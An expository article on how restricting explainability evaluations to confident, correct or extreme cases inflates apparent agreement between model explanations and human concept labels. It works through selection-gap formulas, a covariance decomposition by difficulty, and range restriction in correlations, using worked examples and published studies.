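# How filtering to confident cases can inflate apparent agreement between model explanations and human concepts

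## Explanations, human concepts and the kinds of confidence

Explainability research tries to describe what a machine-learning model does in terms people can understand. Many of its methods use human concepts, such as "striped wing" or "red beak". Researchers test these methods on a set of cases (images, texts or reasoning traces) by comparing the explanation of each case with a human judgement of it. A concept label is a judgement that a named concept is present in or absent from a case. An agreement score is any number that summarises how well explanations and human judgements match.

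An agreement score depends on which cases it includes. Suppose a paper reports that a model's explanations match human concepts in 90% of cases, and a footnote adds that the researchers scored only the images on which the model was at least 95% confident. If 600 of the 1,000 test images passed, the 90% means 540 matches out of 600, and the paper gives no information about the other 400 images. This rule is a confidence filter, and the share of cases it keeps, here 60%, is its coverage. Whether 90% is a fair figure depends partly on what "match" and "confident" meant in that paper.

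### What researchers compare with human concepts

A heat map gives each part of the input, such as an image patch or a word, a number for its contribution to the model's answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes several ways to get these numbers, such as masking a word and measuring how much the output changes. Annotators mark the regions or words they consider relevant, and researchers measure how much these overlap with the heat map. Heat maps show which region mattered but not what the model recognised there, a well-known weakness that Kumar and Ahuja restate in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*.

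Concept bottleneck models address that weakness by design. Such a model predicts a score for each concept on a fixed list, then computes its answer from those scores, usually with a single linear layer (Panousis and Marcos, 2026, *Clarity*). The original training method needs concept labels for every image, which is expensive. A cheaper "post-hoc" variant starts from a finished classifier. For each concept, it takes about 100 images with the concept and 100 without, finds the boundary that best separates the classifier's internal representations of the two sets, and treats the direction across that boundary as the concept. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested this variant on about 11,800 bird photographs labelled for 112 concepts. The labels let them check whether the concept behind a decision was present in the photograph.

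Text descriptions apply to features, which are units inside a model that are active on some inputs. A feature is either a single neuron or a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into simpler parts. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the usual method for vision models. Researchers run a set of images through the model, pick the few that activate the feature most, and prompt another model to describe the feature from them. A good description has to hold for other inputs too. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, argue that it should tell a reader which inputs activate the unit strongly and which do not.

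Language models can also explain their answers in prose. The text may justify an answer, or it may come before the answer as a chain of thought, a step-by-step trace that the final answer depends on. Annotators mostly judge whether each step is correct and whether the steps support the conclusion, so "agreement with human concepts" applies more loosely to written reasoning than to a visual feature such as a bird's beak.

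### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can convince people and still be false about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who could already see how the model reasons would not need an explanation.

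They illustrate this with an invented system that draws heat maps over text. The map highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users of this system would get better at spotting wrong answers, even though the maps have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. If a filter then kept only the correct answers, annotators would see only maps that highlight content words, so the explanations would seem more plausible even though the method would be just as unfaithful as before.

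Real methods show a milder form of the same split. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, scored heat-map techniques on three tasks. They measured how much the heat maps overlapped with words that people had marked, and separately how much the model's performance fell as they masked the highest-scoring words. Techniques that did well on one measure did not reliably do well on the other. Sun reports a similar tension for heat maps that link pairs of phrases. These did best on most properties, but their agreement with annotators traded off against one of the faithfulness measures.

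Kumar and Ahuja studied methods that discover concepts without labels. They tried to rebuild the model's output from each explanation using a simple weighted sum. In their object-recognition test, one method recovered the model's top answer 98.9% of the time, but the rebuilt probabilities across all classes were off by 0.63, where 1 is the worst possible error. Their measure covers only a model's last layer, where they found that many visually compelling explanations were unfaithful.

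An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems in which one component turns a model's activations into text and another rebuilds the activations from that text. The two components could come to use a code that allows a perfect rebuild but that no person can read.

Text descriptions of features complicate the division a little. Annotators judge whether a dog is in the picture, say, rather than judging the explanation, and the researcher compares their labels with the feature's activations. Agreement therefore tests whether "dog" correctly describes what activates the feature, but not what the feature contributes to the model's answer.

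### Four agreement scores

Take one concept, "red beak", and 1,000 images. The counts below are invented.

| | Annotators: present | Annotators: absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept in the explanation** | a = 20 | b = 20 |
| **Concept not in the explanation** | c = 30 | d = 930 |

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which the two sides coincide:

percent agreement = (a + d) / n = 950 / 1,000 = 95%

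The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because annotators saw a red beak in only 50 images and the explanations missed 30 of them. A method that left red beaks out of every explanation would also reach 95%.

Kappa corrects for this. Cohen's version, in the notation of *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, subtracts the agreement that two independent raters would reach by chance if they used "present" as often as the two sides actually did:

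chance agreement = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / n² = 0.914

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = 0.42

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and negative values are worse than chance. The method that never includes red beaks has a kappa of 0. Kappa also depends on how a paper defines chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions, including one that models each rater as a fair coin, which fixes chance agreement at 0.5. With that definition, the table above would give a kappa of 0.90.

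Pearson correlation suits graded values, such as the strength of an activation (x) and the fraction of annotators who saw the concept (y):

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

It runs from −1 to 1. With "present" coded as 1 and "absent" as 0, the red-beak table gives 0.42, about the same as Cohen's kappa.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures ranking. Pair every case that has the concept with every case that lacks it, and count how often the case with the concept has the higher score:

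AUC = (pairs in the right order + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The red-beak table gives 0.69.

These scores diverge for rare concepts, and most concepts are rare. Panousis and Marcos report a bottleneck model whose concept predictions agreed with the labels 88.2% of the time on bird photographs, although only 18% of the concepts it marked as active were in the labels. For another model, the figures were 90.1% and 53%. Percent agreement hardly separates the two models because it also counts the concepts that are correctly left inactive. One bird in their examples has 30 of the 312 possible attributes, so an explanation that marked none as active would agree with the labels on 90% of them.

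AUC can hide errors as well. Oikarinen and colleagues took the correct concept labels for a unit and added random false ones until there were twice as many labels. This should lower any useful score. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 10 images out of 1,000 that contain its concept. If we add 10 false labels and use the labels to predict when the unit is active, AUC falls from 1 to 0.995 and percent agreement from 100% to 99%, while Pearson correlation falls from 1 to 0.70. In their experiments on real vision and language models, AUC detected the change for 59% of units and Pearson correlation for 99.9%.

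### Four filters that all pass for "confidence"

"Confident cases" can be selected in any of four ways. The last column of the table covers only the filter, because computing the agreement score usually requires human judgements anyway.

| Filter | What has to pass the threshold | Human labels the filter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | The probability that the model assigns to its own answer | None |
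| Activation strength | The value of one feature on the case | None |
| Annotator certainty | How sure the annotators were, or how many of them agreed | Several concept labels per case, or ratings of certainty |
| Correctness | Whether the model's answer is right | The right answer to the task, but no concept labels |

Model confidence is read directly from the output. Filtering by it follows the same rule as selective prediction, in which a system declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. High confidence does not mean that a case is clear to people. Atanasova and colleagues cite earlier work in which models stayed confident after researchers had removed most of the words and left what looked like nonsense. They also give a reason to expect a link between confidence and explanations. An unsure model has presumably found no strong sign of any answer, so no word in its heat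 map should get a high score. If so, a confidence filter removes the flattest heat maps. This does not establish that the remaining ones agree better with people, and the study reports confidence and human agreement as separate properties.

Activation strength measures the response of a single feature and is not direct evidence about the model's answer. For example, a feature for water can reach its maximum on a photograph that the model misclassifies. Researchers typically keep only the inputs with the highest activations, such as the top 5%.

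Annotator certainty is the only one of these filters based on the same kind of judgement as the agreement score. It differs from rounding, though the two are easy to confuse. Oikarinen and colleagues round several raters' votes to a single label, which is "present" if at least half the votes are positive. An image with three positive votes out of five is therefore labelled "present" and stays in the data, whereas a filter for unanimous cases would remove it.

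Researchers often use correctness as a proxy for confidence, assuming that a right answer shows the model understood the case. Aysel and colleagues found that the concept that weighed most in the model's decision was present in 55.4% of the correctly classified images and in 49.3% of the whole test set. Another of their measures averages the concept scores for each bird species over correctly classified images only, which a reader who skips the formula would miss. Jacovi and Goldberg object to relying on correct answers when the aim is faithfulness, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones.

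When cases are filtered by the model's confidence or a feature's activation, a user can tell whether a new, unlabelled image belongs with the kept cases. Filtering by correctness or annotator certainty requires people to label the image first.

### Claims about kept cases and claims about all cases

In the example of the 1,000 images, the 90% is a correct subset score, which is the agreement score on the kept cases. The population score is the agreement score on all the cases a claim is about. If 200 of the other 400 explanations matched, the population score would be 74%. The selection gap, which is the subset score minus the population score, would then be 16 percentage points.

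Reporting the 90% can be reasonable. If a hospital shows doctors an explanation only when the model's confidence reaches 95%, the subset score describes the explanations they see. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly allow that an explanation method that is not faithful in general may be faithful enough to use on some region of inputs.

Most readers will take the sentence "explanations match human concepts in 90% of cases" to cover all 1,000 images, and probably future images of the same kind. A score from 600 selected images cannot support that, however carefully the researchers measured it. The data support a narrower claim, that 90% of explanations matched on the 60% of test images where the model was at least 95% confident.

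## The gap between the score on kept cases and the score on all cases

In a new set of 1,000 cases, the model might be confident on 400. Its explanations match human judgement on 360 of those (90%) and on 330 of the other 600 (55%), or 690 in all. The subset score is then 90%, the population score is 69%, and the selection gap is 21 percentage points.

The gap in this example exists because matches are more common among the cases the filter keeps, not because anyone made a mistake. A short formula gives the gap's exact size.

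### A formula for the gap

Give each case two numbers. A is 1 if the explanation agrees with the human judgement and 0 if it does not. S is 1 if the filter keeps the case and 0 if it drops it. Write E[ ] for the average over all cases. The population score is then E[A]. The coverage is E[S], which equals P(S=1), the probability that the filter keeps a randomly chosen case. The product AS is 1 only when a case both agrees and passes the filter, so the subset score is E[AS] / E[S]. Subtracting one score from the other gives:

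selection gap = E[AS] / E[S] − E[A]

= (E[AS] − E[A] · E[S]) / E[S]

= Cov(A, S) / P(S=1)

The numerator in the second line is the covariance of A and S. It is positive when the two tend to be 1 on the same cases and negative when one tends to be 1 where the other is 0. In the example, E[AS] is 0.36 and E[A] · E[S] is 0.69 × 0.40 = 0.276, so the covariance is 0.084. Dividing by 0.40 gives 0.21, the 21 points found by counting.

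The derivation uses only algebra, so it holds for any filter and any set of cases, without causal assumptions. It therefore gives the size of the gap but does not explain it. A can also be a graded value, such as the overlap between a heat map and the words annotators marked, provided the agreement score is an average over cases. The formula does not cover kappa, correlations or AUC, because they are not averages over cases.

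Survey statisticians have long used the same relation, with people who answer a questionnaire as the kept cases and people who don't as the excluded cases. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit one version to Bethlehem, who in 1988 used each person's probability of responding in place of S. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) gives the exact version for large nonrandom samples. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derived it for tests of written reasoning that keep only correct answers.

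Another way of writing the gap, which appears in *Proxy pattern mixture analysis for survey nonresponse*, is easier to do in one's head:

selection gap = share of cases excluded × (score on kept cases − score on excluded cases)

Here that is 0.6 × (90 − 55) = 21 points. Both versions require the results for the excluded cases. In a survey this is the difficulty, as Flygare and Hedlin point out, because the people who did not respond left no answers. A researcher who filters images is better off, because the excluded images are still in the dataset and at worst lack concept labels.

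### When the gap is large and when it is zero

The gap is zero if the filter keeps every case. It is also zero if A and S are uncorrelated, meaning that the excluded cases agree exactly as often as the kept ones. Low coverage is therefore a reason to check for a gap, but it does not prove that there is one.

The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) makes this point about surveys with an example from the Pew Research Center, which compared its usual five-day survey, with a response rate of 25%, to a longer and more rigorous one that reached 50%. The two gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 comparisons. A compilation of 59 studies likewise found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias in the results.

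*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared the categories that four image models and ten people assigned to images generated to target each model. There were two possible categories, and overall the models agreed with people about 50% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. On the images that all ten people had put in the same category, agreement was 45.3% to 54.5%, depending on the model. Keeping only the responses that people had rated "certain" did not raise agreement either. The study compared category judgements, not explanations, but it shows that filtering by annotator certainty can leave a score almost unchanged.

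A third version of the formula separates the things that determine the gap. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) attributes this three-factor split to work by Meng in 2018. Replacing the covariance with a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations gives:

selection gap = correlation of A and S × standard deviation of A × √[(1 − coverage) / coverage]

In the running example, the gap is 0.37 × 0.46 × 1.22 = 0.21. The last factor grows quickly as the filter gets stricter. With a population score of 69% and a correlation of only 0.10, the gap would be 1.5 points at 90% coverage, 5.7 at 40%, and 13.9 at 10%. These figures are not a forecast, because the correlation will usually change too when a researcher moves the threshold. But they show that a weak link between confidence and agreement can produce a large gap when a study keeps only its most confident tenth of cases.

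The formula does not include the number of cases, so with 100,000 cases and the same rates, the gap would still be 21 points. The confidence interval around the 90% would be much narrower, and 69% would be further outside it.

### Easy cases

The most common reason for a positive gap is that some cases are easier than others. In a sharp photograph of a bird in profile, the classifier identifies the species with high confidence. Annotators can see the beak clearly and label it correctly, so an explanation that mentions the beak matches their label. In a blurred photograph of the same bird half hidden by leaves, the classifier's confidence is low and the annotators are guessing, so a mismatch is more likely. Confidence and agreement are both higher for the sharp photograph, although neither causes the other.

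Some evidence supports each half of this account. *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) used 36,000 generated images at three levels of difficulty. People who compared images in pairs ranked their difficulty much as intended (a correlation of 0.87), and the distribution of a model's confidence also fitted the three levels, so the same images were easy for people and for the model. On agreement, Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, compared a vision model's attention maps with records of where people looked. Training the model on human gaze improved the match least on scenes where viewers looked at the same places. Knights attributes this to the untrained model already matching people better on those scenes, which left less room to improve.

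Differences in difficulty alone could produce the entire gap in the running example. Suppose 480 of the 1,000 cases are easy and 520 are hard, and explanations match on 95% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones, whether or not the model is confident. The model is confident on 360 easy cases and 40 hard ones. The kept cases then contain 342 + 18 = 360 matches, or 90%, and the excluded cases contain 114 + 216 = 330, or 55%, as in the original example. The filter raises the score only by increasing the share of easy cases from 48% to 90%.

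Usually difficulty will account for part of the gap. If D is the difficulty level of a case, a standard result in probability, the law of total covariance, splits the covariance exactly:

Cov(A, S) = Cov(E[A | D], E[S | D]) + E[Cov(A, S | D)]

The first term compares levels and is positive when levels with more agreement also have a larger share of confident cases. The second term is the average covariance among cases of the same level. The invented counts below also add up to 360 matches among 400 kept cases and 330 among 600 excluded ones, but here confidence is still related to agreement within each level.

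| Level | Cases | Kept | Matches among kept | Matches among excluded | Matches overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 300 | 285 (95%) | 150 (75%) | 87% |
| Hard | 500 | 100 | 75 (75%) | 180 (45%) | 51% |

Agreement on easy cases is 18 points above the overall 69%, and their coverage is 20 points above the overall 40%. Hard cases are lower than overall by the same amounts. The covariance between levels is therefore 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.036. The covariance within each level is 0.048, and the two parts add up to the earlier total of 0.084. Dividing each part by the overall coverage shows that 9 points of the 21-point gap come from the mix of easy and hard cases and 12 from differences within levels.

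The 12 points do not show a flaw in the explanations. A two-level difficulty rating is crude, and "easy" cases can differ a lot in how easy they are, so a finer scale might move some of the 12 points into the first part. The points could also reflect something that no difficulty rating records. The National Research Council describes a similar problem in surveys. People who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys, so surveys overestimate volunteering. This is true even within demographic groups, so adjusting for demographics cannot remove the error.

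A filter on model confidence also does not simply select easy cases. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) distinguishes a model's certainty about its own response from how hard a problem is for a reference population, and a model can be confident about a problem that is hard for most others. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, checked this for a filter that kept the 10% of reasoning traces in which a model was most confident. In a set of competition mathematics problems, the two hardest of five levels made up 52% of the problems and 49% of the kept traces. The filter barely changed the mix of levels, so difficulty by this measure could explain little of any gap between the scores on kept cases and all cases.

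Models may explain their answers better when they are more confident, even if their confidence is a poor guide to whether the answers are right. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence as high, medium or low, and measured how much their explanations helped another model predict their behaviour. The ratings did not predict whether answers were correct. In the frontier models they predicted how useful the explanations were, but the smaller models showed no consistent trend.

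### An experiment that scored every case

A study can measure this gap only if it scores the excluded cases as well as the kept ones. Pan and Pan did this with arithmetic problems, for which a program can compute every answer they needed. They filtered cases by correctness and measured whether a language model responded properly to a change in one step of a calculation.

Each problem is a small network of whole-number operations in which later steps use earlier results. In an invented example, step 1 is 4 + 3, step 2 doubles the result, and step 3 subtracts 5, which gives 9. An edited version changes the line for step 2 to "12 (given)" and keeps everything else the same, so the right answer becomes 7.

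The model received the original and the edited problem separately. A problem passed the filter if the model answered the original correctly. The model "complied" if its answer to the edited problem matched the program's new answer. In the example, a model that ignored the change and repeated 9 would not comply. In the notation above, S is correctness on the original and A is compliance. The program supplied the right answer to every edited problem, so Pan and Pan could score compliance even when the model got the original wrong.

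Pan and Pan tested four deployments whose accuracy was less than perfect. A deployment is a model as one provider serves it. They report results by deployment because the same model name behaved differently on two services.

| Deployment | Problems | Coverage (accuracy) | Population score | Subset score | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
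| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

In the main run, GLM-5.3 answered 515 of the 1,000 original problems correctly and complied on 299 of those, or 58.1%. It also complied on 208 of the 485 problems it got wrong, for a total of 507 out of 1,000, or 50.7%. The covariance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515 = 0.038, and dividing it by 0.515 gives the gap of 7.4 points.

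All four gaps are positive, but only the top two are statistically significant on their own. The other two runs were too small to be conclusive. Pan and Pan estimated from a pilot that reliably detecting a gap of 1.6 points would take more than 5,000 problems, but the GLM-5.2 run had 100.

In their planned main test, which pooled the four deployments, the odds of compliance were 1.70 times as high on correctly answered problems as on the others (p < 0.000001). Most of that evidence comes from GLM-5.3, and without it the result is weaker but still significant (p = 0.025). The association is modest throughout, with correlations between correctness and compliance of 0.06 to 0.15 based on the published counts.

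Two other models answered every problem correctly, so the filter kept every case and their gaps were exactly zero. These runs are useful for checking the calculation, but they add no evidence about selection.

### How much of the gap was difficulty

As a measure of difficulty, Pan and Pan used the number of operations in a problem that they could have edited. These are the GLM-5.3 results at each count:

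| Operations | Problems | Coverage | Population score | Subset score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 75% | 92.2% | 94.2% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 104 | 66% | 75.0% | 73.9% | −1.1 |
| 3 | 232 | 56% | 37.9% | 40.8% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 223 | 51% | 42.6% | 49.6% | 7.0 |
| 7 | 100 | 42% | 32.0% | 40.5% | 8.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 36% | 41.5% | 50.0% | 8.5 |
| 11 | 103 | 30% | 55.3% | 61.3% | 6.0 |

Coverage falls steadily as problems get longer. The filter keeps three quarters of the one-operation problems and fewer than a third of the longest, so short problems are overrepresented among the kept cases. Compliance is also very high on the shortest problems, so the filter selects for ease, as described above. Differences between operation counts account for 3.1 of the 7.4 points in the gap (42.8%), and differences among problems with the same count account for the other 4.2.

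The 42.8% share is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 26.8% to 69.1%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the corresponding share is 21.9%, but its interval runs from −39% to 112%, which includes every value from 0% to 100%.

Operation count is also an odd measure of difficulty, because compliance falls sharply from one operation to three, then wavers, and is back up to 55% at eleven. Pan and Pan suggest that the longest problems may consist of simple chains that are easier to follow than branching ones, or that the rise may be chance. By the published counts, the 115 one-operation problems account for about two thirds of the between-count part. When Pan and Pan grouped the same problems by how far the edit moved the right answer, the share fell to 26.6%.

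They also tried to correct the subset score by reweighting, which means counting some kept problems more heavily so that their mix of operation counts resembles that of the full set. This lowered the GLM-5.3 score from 58.1% to 56.4% or 55.5%, depending on how the weights were set. The score on all problems was 50.7%, so reweighting removed only 23% to 34% of the gap. A researcher who had scored only the correct answers and reweighted them this way would still have been about five points too high. In most studies this error would go unnoticed, because there would be no score on all problems to compare with.

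The cause of the rest is unclear. The paper also shows how selecting correct answers could by itself create an association, a form of collider bias, if a model sometimes reaches answers by a shortcut. Its detector found no shortcut use in these runs, although it could have missed a model that copied a correct hint without mentioning it.

### What the experiment can say about human concepts

This experiment differs somewhat from the case of concept-based explanations in both its filter and its outcome. It filters on whether the model is right, which doesn't always match whether it is confident, so a filter on confidence might give a larger gap, a smaller one or a negative one. The outcome, compliance, compares the model's answer with a program's, so it involves no human concept or annotator.

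Compliance also requires correct arithmetic. A model that uses the edited value but makes an error in the next line fails the test, as does a model that ignores the edit. Arithmetic skill therefore helps a model pass both the filter and the test, so some of the gap may reflect skill more than faithful reasoning. On problems the model originally got wrong, the deployments complied 38% to 51% of the time, though Pan and Pan acknowledge that it is hard to say what compliance means in those cases.

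When Pan and Pan's software could not read an answer, they counted it as a failure to comply, which made the gaps a little larger. GLM-5.3 had 72 such answers, and 41 were on problems the model had got wrong, which lowered the population score more than the subset score. Without the unreadable answers, the GLM-5.3 gap is 7.1 points instead of 7.4. The other three gaps shrink by 0.1 to 0.8 points, and all four stay positive.

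Pan and Pan published the counts in their tables but withheld the raw logs and the models' responses, so outsiders can check the calculations but not the scoring. Their evidence is also limited to arithmetic, because the logic problems they tried were so easy that there were hardly any wrong answers to exclude.

Aysel and colleagues studied bird photographs in which people had labelled the concepts, so their data are closer to the question in one respect. Their figures for how often the main concept was present give a selection gap of 6.1 points, again from filtering by correctness. This is close to the GLM-5.3 figure, but probably by coincidence, because the two measures are so different.

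### Why the same filter can lower a score

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) also compared correct and incorrect answers in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, but their result was in the opposite direction. They gave six language models 150 medical exam questions and asked each model to name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. A case's score is the share of its named concepts whose removal changed the answer.

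The average score was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones. Since 716 of the 900 answers were correct, keeping only those would lower the average by about 4 points. The score also tended to be higher on harder questions, measured by how many of the models got them wrong, though only 23 questions counted as hard.

A likely reason is that an easy question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis. If one is removed, the others still lead to the same answer, even if the model did use the missing clue. Hard questions may also score highly because a model that is close to guessing can change its answer after any edit, relevant or not. In line with this, Bolla and colleagues found lower scores where a model answered more consistently across repeated runs (a correlation of −0.47).

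The same pattern appears when researchers edit the reasoning instead of the question. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted an error into one step of a model's chain of thought and made the model continue from there. The error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of trials on school mathematics, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The school mathematics trials used different kinds of error, but the other two sets shared the same five, and each of these led to wrong answers more often on the hard reasoning tasks, by 12 to 24 points. Jia and Mu used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so they didn't measure the gap between kept cases and all cases, but this rate was lower on easier tasks even among the kept cases.

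*Reasoning Theater* (2026) offers a possible explanation. On easier questions, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations could identify the final answer almost from the start of the reasoning, well before a reader of the text could. If the answer is already fixed, changing a later step will often not change it.

These results are compatible with those of Pan and Pan because the tests measure different things. Pan and Pan's test requires the right new answer, which is easier to reach on an easy problem. The tests by Bolla and colleagues and by Jia and Mu only require the answer to change, and it tends not to on an easy problem. Comparing explanations with concept labels is probably closer to Pan and Pan's test, since a clear photograph helps both the model and the annotator. A positive gap is therefore a reasonable guess for a filter that favours easy cases, but finding its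 size, and even its sign, requires scoring some of the cases that the filter left out.

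## How filtering changes a correlation, and the formulas that correct it

The formula for the selection gap does not apply to correlations, and a filter that raises percent agreement can lower the correlation on the same cases.

Researchers generally expect selection to lower a correlation. In a typical example from *Direct Selection*, scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests, had a correlation of 0.66 in the whole data set but only 0.43 among people who scored above 1,200 on the SAT. However, *The occurrence of an increase in correlation with explicit selection* (McGuire, 1986) used a small data set to show that selection can also raise a correlation. McGuire linked the rise to a larger standard deviation, or spread, among the selected cases.

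Filtering can raise or lower a correlation, depending on how it changes the spread of the scores. Keeping only one end of a scale makes a score vary less among the kept cases than among all cases. This is called range restriction, and it usually lowers the score's correlation with other scores. Dropping the middle of the scale makes the score vary more, which is called range enhancement and usually raises the correlation.

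### One correlation under two filters

Suppose an explanation method gives every image a score for the concept "water", positive if it finds water and negative if it does not. Annotators rate the same images on a similar scale. Both scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.50.

One researcher keeps only the images with an explanation score above +1, as a study of a feature might use only the images that activate it most. Another keeps the images above +1 and those below −1, leaving out the unclear ones in between. In the table, "same sign" is percent agreement on whether water is present, and the last row shows the images the second researcher leaves out.

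| Images | Coverage | Spread of explanation score | Correlation | Same sign | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 67% | 0.33 |
| Above +1 | 16% | 0.45 | 0.25 | 80% | 0 |
| Above +1 or below −1 | 32% | 1.59 | 0.68 | 80% | 0.61 |
| Between −1 and +1 | 68% | 0.54 | 0.30 | 60% | 0.21 |

Both filters raise percent agreement from 67% to 80%, because both remove images with explanation scores near 0. For those images, the human score is about equally likely to be positive or negative. The two scores have the same sign 72% of the time when the explanation score is +1, and 88% of the time when it is +2. The rates are the same at −1 and −2, so including the low end doubles the number of images without changing percent agreement.

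The correlation falls to 0.25 under one filter and rises to 0.68 under the other. With thresholds at 2 instead of 1, the correlations would be 0.19 and 0.81. A paper could report any of these numbers for the same method and annotators, depending on the filter and threshold.

Kappa is 0 for explanation scores above +1 because they are all positive, so the 80% is the share of those images in which annotators saw water.

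The correlation is 0.50 across all images, but only 0.30 in the middle of the explanation-score range and 0.25 at either end. Images at one end have similar explanation scores, so there is little variation for the human scores to correlate with. Combining the two ends adds the large difference between them, which raises the correlation sharply.

### Why the spread matters

In this example, the human score equals half the explanation score plus random scatter with a variance of 0.75. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in human scores that the explanation score accounts for:

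r² = slope² × spread² / (slope² × spread² + scatter variance)

All images: 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25, so r = 0.50

Above +1: 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.75) = 0.062, so r = 0.25

Above +1 or below −1: 0.631 / (0.631 + 0.75) = 0.457, so r = 0.68

Only the spread changes from line to line. The slope stays at 0.5 because filtering on the explanation score removes images without changing how human scores depend on explanation scores in the remaining images. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, therefore recommend reporting the raw slope if a study has kept only extreme cases. However, a slope is harder to compare across studies because it depends on the units of both scores.

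The slope also stays unchanged only if the filter acts on the explanation score. If researchers select on the human score, for example by keeping images that annotators rated as clearly containing water, the slope changes too. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, illustrate this with two scores whose correlation is 0.60. Keeping only the top half on the outcome measure lowered the correlation to 0.41 and reduced the slope.

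Dropping the middle inflates a correlation most when it starts near 0.5, as in the 0.50 example, and less as it approaches 0 or 1 (Preacher, 2015). With the same thresholds of +1 and −1, a correlation of 0.10 would rise only to 0.16, and one of 0.90 to 0.96.

### Extreme groups in psychology

Psychologists have been leaving out people who score in the middle of a scale for more than a century, a practice they call the extreme groups approach. Preacher and colleagues cite a 1900 study in which Alfred Binet compared the 5 children judged most intelligent in a class of 32 with the 6 judged least intelligent. In a modern version, researchers might give a large group an extraversion questionnaire and then observe conversations only among people who scored in the top and bottom quarters.

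This is useful when observation is expensive. A researcher who can observe only 100 people is more likely to detect a relationship by choosing them from the two ends than by choosing them at random. Preacher and colleagues accept the method for detecting a relationship and its direction, but reject it for estimating the relationship's strength, because the correlation will be too high.

They also strongly advise against discarding the middle cases after measuring everyone. This saves no money and usually makes a real relationship harder to detect, because it leaves fewer cases. The same distinction applies to images. A team that can pay for only 500 annotations might reasonably choose images with extreme explanation scores if it only wants to know whether the scores are related to human judgements. If it already had labels for every image, it would have no such reason to drop the uncertain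 ones.

Scores in the middle can be more reliable than scores at either end, although people often justify dropping the middle by saying that scores there are mostly noise. Preacher and colleagues calculated the reliability of a hypothetical 15-item questionnaire, which is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than measurement error. Reliability was 0.81 for everyone, 0.42 for the middle half, 0.35 for each outer quarter and 0.88 for the two outer quarters together. The combined outer quarters had the highest reliability only because the people in them were so different from each other.

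The result depends on the questionnaire, which measured people near the middle best because its items were of medium difficulty. It means that a rise in reliability after filtering is not evidence that the excluded cases were noisy, though it does not show that annotators label unclear images reliably.

An extreme score can also be partly due to chance. Preacher and colleagues simulated two measurements of the same 1,000 people that correlated at 0.90. Of the people who scored in the top or bottom quarter on the first measurement, 76% scored in the same quarter on the second. When the correlation was 0.80, 69% did. Similarly, if a model's confidence varies from run to run, a confidence threshold will keep somewhat different cases each time.

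Researchers' choice of what to include in a data set can widen its range without any filtering. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) reviews how researchers test automatic metrics for machine-written summaries, usually by correlating the metrics' scores with human ratings. The creators of one data set included summaries from models trained for only 250 steps, to ensure differences in quality. This helps to check that a metric can recognise a bad summary, but it probably also gives a higher correlation than the metric would achieve on summaries from good models alone, which are the ones most people need to compare.

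### Correcting for a filter on the score itself

If a filter changes only the spread, the spread is enough to undo its effect. Let r be the correlation among the kept cases, R the correlation among all cases, and U the full spread of the explanation score divided by its spread among the kept cases. Then:

R = rU / √[1 + r²(U² − 1)]

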